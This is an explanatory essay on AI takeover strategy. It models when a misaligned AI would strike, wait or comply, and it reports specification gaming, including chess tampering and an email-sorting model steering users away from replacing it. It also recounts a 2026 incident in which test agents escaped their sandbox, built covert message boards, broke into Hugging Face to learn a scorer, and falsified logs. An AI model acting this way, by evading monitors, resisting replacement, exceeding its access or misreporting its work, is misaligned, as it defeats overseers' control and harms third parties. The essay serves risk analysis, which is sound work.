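Japan attacked in 1941 because its leaders expected their position to get worse, while Mao's forces avoided large battles because they expected theirs to improve. A misaligned AI system, meaning one whose aims conflict with its developers', would face a similar question of timing. It could make a takeover attempt, a bid to seize control that humans could not take back, while it was still weak, behave well until it was stronger, or never make an attempt.

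Researchers disagree about whether such systems will exist. Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* argues that a takeover is more likely than not if AI companies race to train the most powerful models they can and two further assumptions hold. Carlsmith is less sure in *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*. Some arguments for the danger start from the claim that most possible motivations would lead an AI to seek power. Carlsmith replies, crediting Ben Garfinkel, that most arrangements of car parts don't form a working car, but that is no reason to expect a car not to work. He considers it "a notably open empirical question" whether developers can select an AI's motivations as reliably as engineers can arrange car parts. The calculations below assume a misaligned system and compare how well each choice would serve its aims.

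### The attempt-or-wait calculation

Let *p* be the system's chance of success if it makes its attempt now. If it waits, it has a chance *s* of lasting until later, which means that its developers don't detect, retrain or replace it in the meantime. It then succeeds with probability *q*. Waiting works with probability *sq*, so it is better than acting now when

*sq* > *p*

Suppose an AI would have a 2% chance of succeeding if it acted now and a 60% chance if it lasted long enough to act later. Waiting is better unless its chance of lasting that long is below 3.3% (0.02/0.6). Even with a 10% chance of lasting, it would succeed 6% of the time by waiting, three times as often as by acting now.

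The main argument that a capable misaligned system would wait is that a weak system's chance of success has the most room to grow, which gives it the strongest reasons to behave well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and called the moment when the system stops cooperating a treacherous turn.

The threat of replacement, however, is a reason to gamble early. Developers retrain their models, retire them when better ones arrive, and may drop a project for unrelated reasons. If half of all remaining systems disappeared each year, a system's chance of lasting would fall to 3.3% after about 4.9 years. The system in the example should therefore wait only if it can raise its chance of success from 2% to 60% in less time than that.

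A system that can choose when to act should wait as long as its chance of succeeding at that moment grows by a larger proportion than its chance of lasting shrinks. The table gives an example in which the system's strength grows quickly at first and then levels off. The last three columns show its overall chance of success for three different yearly chances of lasting.

| Years of waiting | Success if it acts then | Lasts each year with 90% chance | With 40% chance | With 15% chance |
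|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 2% | 2% | 2% | **2%** |
| **1** | 10% | 9% | 4% | 1.5% |
| **2** | 30% | 24% | **4.8%** | 0.7% |
| **3** | 60% | 44% | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| **4** | 80% | **52%** | 2.0% | under 0.1% |
| **5** | 85% | 50% | 0.9% | under 0.1% |

The secure system waits four years and then acts, although another year would make it stronger. A system that is already likely to succeed gains little by waiting, so even a small risk of replacement is reason enough to act. The system with a 15% chance of lasting each year gambles at once. The one in between waits two years and then makes an attempt with a 70% chance of failing. If developers replace models often, the first attempt could therefore come from a system that is far from sure of winning.

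A system loses nothing by being replaced if its successor has the same aims, and it loses only part of what it values if retraining changes those aims slightly. Frequent replacement therefore gives a system reason to act early only if it expects the next model to have different aims.

The calculation also assumes that the system can estimate its chances, and Carlsmith similarly assumes that its view of its prospects is reasonably accurate. Suppose instead that a system believes it has a 50% chance of succeeding now, when its real chance is 2%, and a 60% chance later. It will act now unless it thinks it has at least an 83% chance of lasting until then. In Jacober and Santos-Pinto's model of tournaments, overconfident contestants play safe to protect an advantage they don't have. Here overconfidence encourages the system to gamble, because it is choosing whether to start the contest.

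### When compliance beats both

So far a system that never makes an attempt has gained nothing. In practice a compliant system might get part of what it wants. Put the value of a successful takeover at 1, the value of a failed one at *f* and the value of lasting compliance at *c*. An attempt with an overall chance of success *P* is worth making only if

*P* > (*c* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

If failure is worth 0 and compliance 0.3, the system needs a chance of success above 30% for an attempt to be worthwhile. If failure is as bad as success is good, so that *f* is −1, it needs more than 65%. The cautious system in the first example has a 90% chance of lasting and a 60% chance of success later, which gives it a 54% chance overall. It should make its attempt if failure is worth 0 and comply if failure is worth −1.

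Carlsmith argues that the classic case for worrying about AI takeover hides this trade-off by assuming that takeover would be very easy. He gives Bostrom's example of an AI told to make at least one paperclip, which takes over the world to keep checking that the paperclip exists and to make spares. Such a small benefit could only justify a takeover that required almost no effort or resources and was almost certain to work. If the chance of success is well below 100%, the AI's choice also depends on how bad failure would be for it and how much better success would be than its best peaceful alternative.

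The number of ways an AI could take power matters for the same reason. Developers may be able to train a system not to lie to people or break into data centers. A system with many other ways to take over could use one that involves neither. But if it could succeed only by lying or hacking, its aversion to them might be enough to make it comply, even if developers had instilled that aversion imprecisely.

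A system also has to care about the distant future to gain from either gambling early or waiting for a better opportunity. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that must fetch coffee within five minutes. Taking over the world doesn't help it if it can't do so in that time.

Compliance can be the better choice even for a system that is almost certain to be replaced. Suppose the system with a 2% chance now and a 60% chance later has only a 1% chance of lasting. By the earlier rule it should act at once, because waiting succeeds only 0.6% of the time. But that rule treats peaceful replacement as no better than a failed attempt. If the system values peaceful replacement at more than about 1.4% of the value of a successful takeover, it should wait. Similarly, the leader who gambles for resurrection stops doing so once a larger defeat would be sufficiently worse for him than a smaller one.

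Some people who doubt that AI systems would attempt a takeover expect them to pursue their aims through trade. A skilled system could earn money, argue for its values or seek legal rights, as people with unusual goals do now. Most people and small countries also survive among much stronger neighbors that could combine to rob them, partly because the robbers would lose more than they gained. Others argue that this protection weakens as the gap in power grows. If AI systems came to do almost all useful work, people might have little to trade, but the land and materials they depended on would still be valuable to others.

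Whether a system would accept a modest share through trade also depends on its attitude to risk. The table shows the smallest guaranteed share of the world's resources that a system would prefer to an all-or-nothing gamble, under three ways it might value such a share.

| Value of a share grows with | Instead of a 54% chance of everything | Instead of a 2% chance of everything |
|---|---|---|
| **The share itself** | 54% | 2% |
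| **Its square root** | 29% | 0.04% |
| **Its tenth root** | 0.2% | almost nothing |

The system in the last row gets half of the possible value from a thousandth of the resources, so a tiny share is enough to secure its cooperation. The system in the first row is indifferent to risk and needs a much better offer. At the other extreme, a system whose aims require nearly everything gets no value from a modest share. Like the gambler who must reach a target, it would take any chance of success, however small, over a safe partial result.

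A system that doesn't mind risk may also ruin itself before it becomes dangerous. If it can repeatedly stake everything on a bet that doubles its resources 55% of the time and otherwise destroys them, each bet raises its average resources by 10%. After ten bets, the average is 2.6 times the starting amount, but the system has lost everything more than 99.7% of the time.

### Why the two sides might fail to make a deal

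Even if trade can serve both sides better than fighting, they still need a deal that each can trust. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein examines this problem using the bargaining theory of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. The theory starts from the fact that war destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over.

Suppose a war would destroy 20% of the disputed resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side could then expect to get 40% of the resources (0.5 × 0.8) by fighting, so both would do better with any division that gave each of them more than that. This raises the question of why wars happen at all, and Goldstein thinks three of the usual explanations apply especially strongly to AI.

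One reason the AI and humans might fail to agree on how to divide resources is that they disagree about who would win a war. If the AI thinks it would win 70% of the time, it will demand at least 56% of the resources. If the humans think they would win 60% of the time, they will demand at least 48%. The demands add up to 104%, so no division satisfies both. Goldstein expects such disagreements because nobody has fought a war like this and because a benchmark score doesn't translate into a chance of victory. People may also refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent, and either side may bluff.

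Even two sides that agree about their chances of winning may go to war if power is shifting between them. Suppose that humans control all the resources, that fighting destroys a fifth of the value, and that the AI would win 10% of the time if they fought today and 60% of the time later. Suppose also that the period before the shift accounts for a tenth of the total value and the period after it for the rest. If the humans fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of the total. If they keep the peace, they hold everything at first, but later the AI can demand at least 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, because it could expect that much from fighting. The humans would then get at most 52% of the later value, and at most about 57% overall, so they do better by fighting now.

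A promise would solve the problem if both sides could rely on it. If the AI could bind itself to take only 20% later, the humans would get 82% overall and the AI 18%. Both would do better than in a war today, which would give the AI only 8%. But once the AI was stronger, nothing would stop it from demanding more. Goldstein argues that humans couldn't trust such a promise, so they would have a reason to start a preventive war, and an AI that foresaw this might strike first.

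Preventive action by humans lowers an AI's chance of lasting if it waits, so humans who expect the AI to grow stronger may push it to act early. AI systems as a group could be gaining power, as Goldstein expects, while any single system faced decline because its successor would be more capable. The older system's position would then be more like Japan's in 1941 than like that of Mao's guerrillas.

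Some of the most important bargains would shift power between the two sides. Humans might ask AI systems to accept an off switch, which would weaken the systems in every later dispute. AI systems might ask for the right to improve themselves, and even a limited right would make them somewhat stronger in the next negotiation. Goldstein compares this to the Golan Heights, high ground that is hard to divide because it would give either side a decisive military advantage.

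His third explanation is that a war with AI systems might be hard to limit once it began. Human enemies have sometimes limited their wars by stopping at a coastline or leaving each other's cities alone. AI systems might have no cities, civilians or territory, so the two sides would have fewer obvious limits to observe. An attempt that began with limited aims could then become a fight for complete control.

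The argument about shifting power is strongest if AI abilities grow in sudden jumps. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon, which found that rational opponents may avoid war when power shifts gradually, because they can keep adjusting the terms of a deal. He expects jumps because some abilities have appeared abruptly as developers trained larger models, and because AI systems may speed up their own development. His argument also applies only to AI systems about as powerful as humans. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have little need to bargain.

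### How AI players act when winning and losing

Researchers cannot observe a misaligned system deciding whether to attempt a takeover, but they have watched many AI systems win and lose games. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, became known for narrow wins. In 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) explains that programs of this type maximize their chance of winning and ignore the score. When they are ahead, they often give up points.

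*SAI* (2019) measured the effect with Leela Zero, a strong Go program of the same type, because AlphaGo wasn't publicly available. Leela Zero won all 200 of its games against a much weaker network. Two strong amateurs examined 20 of its wins and 20 of those by SAI, a program playing for a high score. Leela Zero won by an average of 6.3 points and SAI by 16.0. The amateurs found no wasteful moves in 11 of Leela Zero's games and 18 of SAI's, although Leela Zero had won more games overall.

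These narrow wins look like the caution that the Z rule recommends to a leader, but losing some of those points probably didn't make the win any safer. When every reasonable move is almost certain to win, a program that ignores the score has almost no basis for choosing between them.

The same indifference can affect a program that is losing. AlphaGo lost only the fourth game of its 2016 match against Lee. After Lee's 78th move turned that game around, AlphaGo played several moves that baffled professional commentators, including some that simply lost points, and later resigned. Probably every sensible move now led to defeat, so the program preferred moves that would work only if Lee missed an obvious reply. Such a move resembles a Hail Mary, but it has almost no chance against a champion. The chess engines that play at material odds do better because they model human mistakes more accurately.

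Later programs gave the score some weight. KataGo, which David Wu introduced in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), adds a limited bonus for a better score to the reward for winning. This rewards good play even when the result is nearly settled. The bonus has to be limited because a program that maximized its average score would gamble too much. It could choose a 20% chance of winning by 40 points over a 90% chance of winning by half a point.

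How Go programs play when ahead or behind follows from the goal their designers gave them. Their play shows that changing a system's goal can change how it handles a lead, but it can't show what goal a misaligned system would have. A Go program also doesn't choose when the contest starts, and it gains nothing by declining to fight.

Language models have sometimes tried to cheat when they couldn't win fairly. In early 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems, asked seven models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any of them. According to TIME, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 37% of trials and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. Two other models tried only after hints from the researchers, and OpenAI's newer o1 and o3-mini never tried. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, called the figures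 approximate because companies change their models without notice.

A related test found much higher rates for some of the same models. Malmqvist (2025), in *Winning at All Cost*, described a lost tic-tac-toe position to three models, asked each what it would do, and counted any proposal to edit the game's files as an attempt to get around the rules. The rate was 37.1% for o3-mini, 27.5% for R1 and 17.5% for o1, but it depended heavily on the instructions. No model proposed an edit without introductory instructions, while 77.3% of responses did when the instructions said that the models always find a creative way to win. When the instructions said that the models never consider a losing move, more than half of each model's responses proposed ending the session.

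In these tests, honest play was hopeless and a failed attempt to cheat carried no penalty. A contestant that cared only about the result would always cheat, yet the models often didn't. Their inhibitions or their interpretation of the instructions apparently mattered more than the state of the game. Neither test compared losing positions with winning ones, so they don't show that losing caused the tampering.

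Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, described the chess and tic-tac-toe settings as toys and tested a wider range of behavior. Every leading model they tested exploited flaws in its instructions at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. In four pairs of models, the version with more reasoning training did so 32% to 170% more often. Letting a model abandon an impossible task, or telling it not to exploit a particular flaw, substantially reduced the behavior but did not end it. A system with an acceptable way to stop has less reason to gamble, as in the calculation with compliance.

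In one of the eight settings, a model sorts a user's emails, and one message suggests replacing the email assistant with a better one. The researchers measured how much more often the model told the user to ignore this message than a similar one about replacing a different assistant. They interpret such a difference as an attempt to protect the model's rating. Telling a user to ignore an email is far less serious than attempting a takeover, but it is a small example of the response to replacement that the theory predicts.

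According to Fortune (2025), Palisade's researchers cautioned that cheating at chess doesn't mean that machines will take over the earth, although it adds to the evidence that making AI agents safe "is not solved yet." Tests of this kind would also mostly catch systems that act early or carelessly, because a misaligned system that was waiting for a better opportunity would have a reason to play honestly.

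In a simulation of nuclear crises, one model escalated further when it faced a deadline. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Without a stated deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight. Its highest escalation level in each game rose from a median of 175 to a median of 900, on a scale where 450 means using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 means all-out nuclear war.

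In the attempt-or-wait calculation, a deadline reduces the chance of acting later to zero, so a side that expects to lose should gamble before it arrives. GPT-5.2's play fits this pattern. On the second-to-last turn of one game, Claude held a large territorial lead and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint for weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. The menu also included eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model chose any of them during the tournament, even when it was losing.

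The sample is small, however. If deadlines had no effect, all six of GPT-5.2's wins would still fall in the games with deadlines about 3% of the time. Payne also notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as a threat to a regime's survival, which may have contributed to the change. Each model played a national leader, and the simulation gave one of the two sides a risk-tolerant leadership style. The refusal to concede may therefore reflect how the models thought such leaders would behave.

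## Could humans or an AI choose the number of decisive events?

Stalling helps a basketball underdog only if the favorite can't speed the game up again. Control over the number of decisive events would matter in the same way in a conflict between humans and a misaligned AI, but no rules would set how much control each side has. That would depend on who can start such an event, who can refuse or end one, who notices that one has begun, and how much a single loss would harm each side.

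### Starting, refusing and stopping

Humans decide whether there is a contest, because an AI system that nobody builds can't attempt a takeover. They also decide how many systems to run and what each can access. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialized chips, which only a few companies make, so governments could in principle limit how many such models exist. Developers can also release a model in stages, starting with a few testers, so that any dangerous behavior may appear before many people rely on the model.

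Once a capable system is running, it has more control over the timing. A misaligned system could behave well through a hundred tests and releases, then act at the next one, when its chance of success was best, as in the attempt-or-wait calculation. So the number of releases, which humans control, is not the same as the number of decisive events. An AI can also work faster than people and run as many copies at once, so it could start several events before humans had responded to the first.

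Having many institutions both helps and hurts humans. An AI trying to take control might have to overcome several governments, armies and companies. If it faced five independent obstacles and had an even chance against each, it would get past all five only about 3% of the time. But an attempt could start at any institution that builds powerful AI. If five developers each have an independent 2% chance of losing control of a system, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%.

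Humans avoid a decisive event by not building a system or by shutting it down. If one developer halts its training, its rivals' systems can still make an attempt. To gain the advantage of an underdog with the right to stop, humans would have to stop building stronger systems while still in control and prevent every developer from starting again.

An AI can avoid a decisive event by complying with humans, much as guerrillas avoid battle. Researchers can try to provoke it into defying them early by giving it a fake opportunity in a test, but it can ignore the opportunity if it suspects a test.

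Either side might be unable to end an event once it has begun. A developer can switch off a system that runs only on the developer's own machines, but not one that has copied itself elsewhere. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are building emergency shutoffs, and that researchers don't yet know whether humans could stop a system designed to evade them.

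### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI systems made by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack is a real example of humans trying to notice and stop many AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a string of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the test without some of its usual safeguards, in an environment meant to keep the agents off the internet and away from each other. But the agents all downloaded software packages from the same internal service, Artifactory, and found ways to leave messages there and reach the internet through it.

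In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes earlier signs of trouble:

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| **26 May** | Reached the internet through Artifactory | A team saw some of the messages and internet use at about this time |
| **26–27 June** | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
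| **4–7 July** | Used Artifactory so heavily that it failed | Rebuilt it, blocked the known flaws and resumed hacking tests |
| **8 July** | Reached the internet again | Did not detect it |
| **11–13 July** | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect it |
| **19–20 July** | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | Investigated an alert, stopped the test and traced the earlier attack |

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored on 20 July, 12 days after the agents reached the internet and nine days after the break-in began. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the passwords and keys after its own investigation. In one part of the attack, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running commands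 on a single Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines.

Stopping the agents also took several steps. OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July. By 23 July it had shut down the work it knew of that used the family of unreleased models behind most of the attack. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down a saved version it had missed.

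METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of why the agents did this. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research read more than a thousand records of the agents' reasoning. About 1,200 agents posted over 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

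Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to use couldn't get them into the software. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking in. But they believed that the scoring program would read their records and reject a flag obtained that way, a check that OpenAI apparently hadn't built. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

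The attack was therefore an extreme form of cheating on a test. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and the motive METR describes does not include trying to gain control over people. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the behavior as unsafe.

It is still good evidence about noticing and stopping. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and staff correctly linked it to the test but missed the activity's importance. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for such incidents didn't know what the message board meant. Blocking the flaws then held the agents back for less than two days after Artifactory returned. A system trying to take over would have had a stronger reason to hide. Even these agents studied how to alter their own records, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it checked.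 Because the records were so long, METR relied heavily on AI tools for its analysis, and it warns that these tools are often unreliable.

### When one loss is final

In basketball, a team that loses one possession loses two or three points. A successful AI takeover would end the contest, but if humans blocked an attempt, they could face another the next day. This asymmetry changes the rule that the stronger side gains from more events.

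Suppose humans win each event with probability 0.98. If a single loss is final, they must win every time, and their chance of surviving *n* independent events is

0.98^*n*

which is 94% for three events and only 36.4% for fifty. A favorite in every single event can thus be the underdog in the contest as a whole. It should want few decisive events, just as an underdog does in an ordinary contest.

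The calculation assumes that the events are independent and that nothing changes between them. If the 2% risk instead comes from one hidden mistake in the developers' methods, which either makes them lose the first event or doesn't exist, humans survive all fifty events 98% of the time. Fifty copies of one model trying the same thing might also be closer to one attempt than to fifty. The number of events matters most when the attempts differ.

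People may also learn from each event they survive, and the systems they face may get stronger. The table shows the chance of surviving every event if the risk starts at 2% and then stays the same, shrinks by a tenth each time, or grows by a twentieth each time.

| Events | Risk stays at 2% | Risk shrinks by 10% each time | Risk grows by 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 98% | 98% | 98% |
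| **10** | 82% | 88% | 78% |
| **50** | 36% | 82% | 1% |

If the risk shrinks this quickly, further events hardly matter, and humans survive any number of them about 82% of the time. If the risk grows, survival eventually becomes impossible.

The cost of a failed attempt to the AI matters just as much. If a single failure leads humans to shut down the system and all its copies, an AI with a 2% chance succeeds 2% of the time and has every reason to wait. If failure costs it nothing, it can keep trying until it succeeds. Let *a* be its chance in each attempt and *d* the chance that humans notice a failed attempt and stop all later ones. Its chance of ever succeeding is

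*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*d*)

| Chance that humans notice a failure and stop the AI | Chance that the AI eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
| **100%** | 2% |
| **50%** | 4% |
| **10%** | 17% |
| **1%** | 67% |

Humans therefore limit the number of events mostly by noticing failures and acting on them. Stopping the AI after only half of its failures is almost as good as stopping it after all of them, but if humans rarely stop it, the AI goes from hopeless underdog to favorite. At OpenAI in June, *d* was low because the staff who investigated the alert let the test continue.

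Having copies reduces what an AI loses by failing. METR found that some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks because the results would help other agents. A human conspirator who is caught may spend years in prison, but an agent that expects other copies to carry on may lose much less, provided that it cares more about the shared aim than about its own survival.

### One attempt or many recoverable steps?

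Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humanity gets only one real attempt at building a safe superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost every mental task. Developers can practice on weaker systems, but those can't take over, so practice doesn't show how a system would behave if it could. The first system able to take over would be the first real test of the developers' methods, and if those methods failed, nobody would be left to correct them.

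Carlsmith's 2024 essay *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* examines this argument and finds that having only one chance is not alarming in itself. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water has one chance to be right that it isn't poisoned, yet the risk is tiny. People sometimes succeed at difficult projects the first time, as with the moon landing, because they can practice under similar but less dangerous conditions. The argument therefore depends on whether a takeover is likely and whether people can learn enough by practicing with weaker systems. Practice would be much less useful if an AI behaved well only because people were testing it.

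Carlsmith places the first critical try at the moment when AI systems could disempower all humans if they tried. He calls this a decisive strategic advantage and distinguishes four ways it could arise:

- A single AI could succeed without any help from others.
- A group of AI systems could succeed if they coordinated.
- Many systems could succeed without coordinating, if they all sought power within a short period.
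- Many systems could succeed without coordinating, even if they sought power at different times over a long period.

He thinks humans can plausibly prevent the single-AI case by keeping the rest of the world strong enough, and that they should try. A coordinated group is harder to prevent, because people would probably use other powerful AI systems to restrain the first one, and those systems might join it. Preventing systems from communicating would help against a coordinated group but not against separate attempts within a short period. A war or a natural disaster could give many systems a good opportunity at once, and the first visible attempt could encourage the rest. Attempts spread over a long period are easier to handle, because humans have time to recover from each one.

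The Hugging Face attack makes coordination look harder to prevent than a developer might have hoped. The agents exchanged thousands of messages through a service meant for downloading software. After OpenAI removed their original message board, the agents built a new one out of folder names.

Carlsmith adds that people wouldn't necessarily know when the first critical try was happening, and that surviving it might only lead to another with a stronger system. His essay therefore allows for several decisive events, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize one. He also points out that people can learn from failures that don't end in catastrophe, including takeover attempts caught in time. Some critics go further and object to the term "first try." They argue that developers would have tried to align many weaker systems before one could take over, so the attempt with that system would be the last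 try.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea of a single decisive moment. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, with companies giving systems important work only after they have proved reliable in less important work. A system that followed orders in a disastrously literal way would fail long before anyone gave it vital work. They also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that chance plays such a large part in events like wars and elections that a much more intelligent forecaster could predict them only slightly better than skilled people. If they are right, an AI's edge in each event would be smaller than its intelligence suggests.

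Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes that developers of early human-level AI prioritize safeguards for catching and correcting a misaligned model, instead of relying on getting the model right the first time. The plan assumes there will be time to correct the model after a safeguard catches it.

In the terms of the survival table, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the risk in each event to shrink as people learn, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to jump when systems become strong enough to win. The Hugging Face attack fits parts of both accounts. It was a recoverable failure, and OpenAI responded by restricting its test environments and writing clearer rules about who can halt a model. But the company had seen earlier failures and corrected them too narrowly. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the METR investigators calls it a major warning shot that might be the last. A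 recoverable failure reduces later risk only if people draw the right lesson, and OpenAI didn't in June.

Governments might find it still harder to tell what was happening. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials facing a worldwide cyberattack. Establishing who was responsible was a main concern, and the players did not learn until about a week later in game time that AI agents outside human control were behind the attack. An attacker can use such a delay to make more attempts, and officials who blame another country for an AI's attack might start a war.

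### What last-resort measures would cost

If humans failed to stop a dangerous AI early, they would be left with gambles. Vermeer (2025) examined three of them for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He assumed that the AI had spread or was about to spread worldwide, that catastrophe was likely and close, and that the United States had to act quickly and perhaps alone.

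The first is to set off nuclear weapons high above the earth. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. The pulse would be near its strongest over only about 100,000 square kilometers beneath each explosion. Covering the mainland United States would therefore take about 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. A metal-sided building without windows reduces the pulse tenfold, so data centers might survive while the electricity grid, which people depend on, failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the launches for an attack and retaliate.

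Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but probably incomplete. Vermeer considers disrupting the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run its central servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. But many other computers keep copies of the addresses, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI could store the addresses or do without the names. Cutting the physical connections would mean disabling more than a thousand exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables, satellites and many private links. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and humans would then have to find and remove it without the internet.

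The third measure is to release other programs against the AI. One kind would copy itself everywhere and use up the computing power the AI needs, and another would hunt for the AI and delete it. Vermeer calls both speculative and warns that people could lose control of them too.

He concludes that none of these measures is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together before a crisis and concentrate on preventing one. He leaves local measures, such as cutting power to a data center, out of his study, but notes that they would probably be better whenever people could identify the targets. Early detection is also valuable because it lets humans use a small measure instead of a Hail Mary.

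A last-resort measure can lower humanity's chances even when they are already poor. Suppose humans would keep control 20% of the time if they fought on without the nuclear pulse. Suppose also that a pulse either disables the AI or, by wrecking the systems people need, reduces their chance to 5%. The pulse is the better choice only if it has more than about a 16% chance of disabling the AI, because

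*x* + (1 − *x*) × 0.05 = 0.20 when *x* = 0.158

This counts only who ends up in control. The required chance would be even higher if it also counted the people who would die without electricity or in a nuclear war.

### Should a humanity that expects to lose gamble?

The Z rule implies that a side that expects to lose should often accept a worse average in exchange for more variance. People who think an AI catastrophe is nearly certain might conclude that humanity should do the same.

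Soares comes close to this view on one policy. He and Yudkowsky call for an international treaty to stop all work that could lead to superintelligence. Soares told The Spectator that countries should back the treaty with force and, if diplomacy fails, be prepared to bomb data centers even in a rogue state with nuclear weapons. He accepts the risk that such an attack could cause a nuclear war because he thinks the alternative is death for everyone. His conclusion depends heavily on that estimate.

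Yudkowsky has nevertheless warned against desperate gambles in general. On April Fools' Day 2022 he published a LessWrong post announcing a "Death With Dignity" strategy, though he made most of the same points on other days. He thought that humanity was almost certain to lose, and that people should still try to improve its odds even if success remained very unlikely.

He measured progress in log odds, so each doubling of the odds (the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) counts as an equal step. Going from a 0.1% to a 0.2% chance of survival is therefore about as large a step as going from 50% to 67%. A higher known chance always has higher log odds, so the measure doesn't change which gamble is best. Its purpose is to keep people motivated when every plan seems to leave humanity's chance near zero.

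He warned that people who can't bear such odds may assume something convenient is true, because otherwise they would lose, and then plan as if it were. Suppose a plan works half the time if three assumptions hold, and each has a 20% chance of being true. The plan succeeds 0.4% of the time, but a person who has stopped questioning the assumptions will think it succeeds 50% of the time. He also argued that unethical or violent schemes adopted out of despair would usually fail and would damage the trust that better plans need.

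Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts much of this but objects to the slogan. He takes his own from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game. A player who is far behind should work out which cards would save him and play as if one of them will come, even if unlikely, rather than try to limit the damage. Ladish thinks this is the same strategy as Yudkowsky's but that more people will find it motivating.

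His advice resembles that of an underdog's coach, with limits. People have to find a real out before they can play to it, so they may need to spend most of their time looking for one. He says the idea doesn't justify crazy or violent plans, most of which he thinks are unlikely to work.

A card player usually knows which cards are left in the deck, and a basketball coach can read the score. Nobody knows humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI, and informed people's estimates differ enormously. Suppose a group believes that humanity has a 5% chance and that a drastic gamble would raise it to 10%. If the group is right, the gamble doubles humanity's chance. But suppose there is a 20% probability that the group is wrong, and that the real chance is 90% without the gamble and 50% with it. Then:

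| | Estimate correct (80%) | Estimate too pessimistic (20%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No gamble** | 5% | 90% | 22% |
| **Gamble** | 10% | 50% | 18% |

The gamble lowers humanity's overall chance even though the group is probably right. In this example, the group would need to be about 89% sure of its pessimistic estimate for gambling to make sense. Germany's leaders were also too pessimistic when they gambled in 1917.

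People who gamble on humanity's behalf also put others at risk without their consent, as an AI developer does when it neglects safety to win a race. Someone who attacks a data center or releases a self-copying program endangers people who may think the danger the attacker hopes to prevent is much smaller. Those people could also have a better plan, which the gamble might ruin.

The problem grows with the number of people who could act alone. If 20 groups each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that the same harmful gamble is justified, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 64%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues named this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 article. They suggested that people in this position should give weight to the fact that others considered the same choice and held back.

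However, an underdog can also take risks that do little harm when they fail. If researchers try ten ideas for making AI safe, each with an independent 2% chance of working, there is about an 18% chance that at least one works. This reverses the survival calculation, because many attempts help the side that needs only one success. A research idea that fails harmlessly leaves humanity's other chances intact, but a failed nuclear pulse might use them up. People who share Yudkowsky's pessimism therefore have good reason to support many unlikely research projects, and much less reason to support a single irreversible act.
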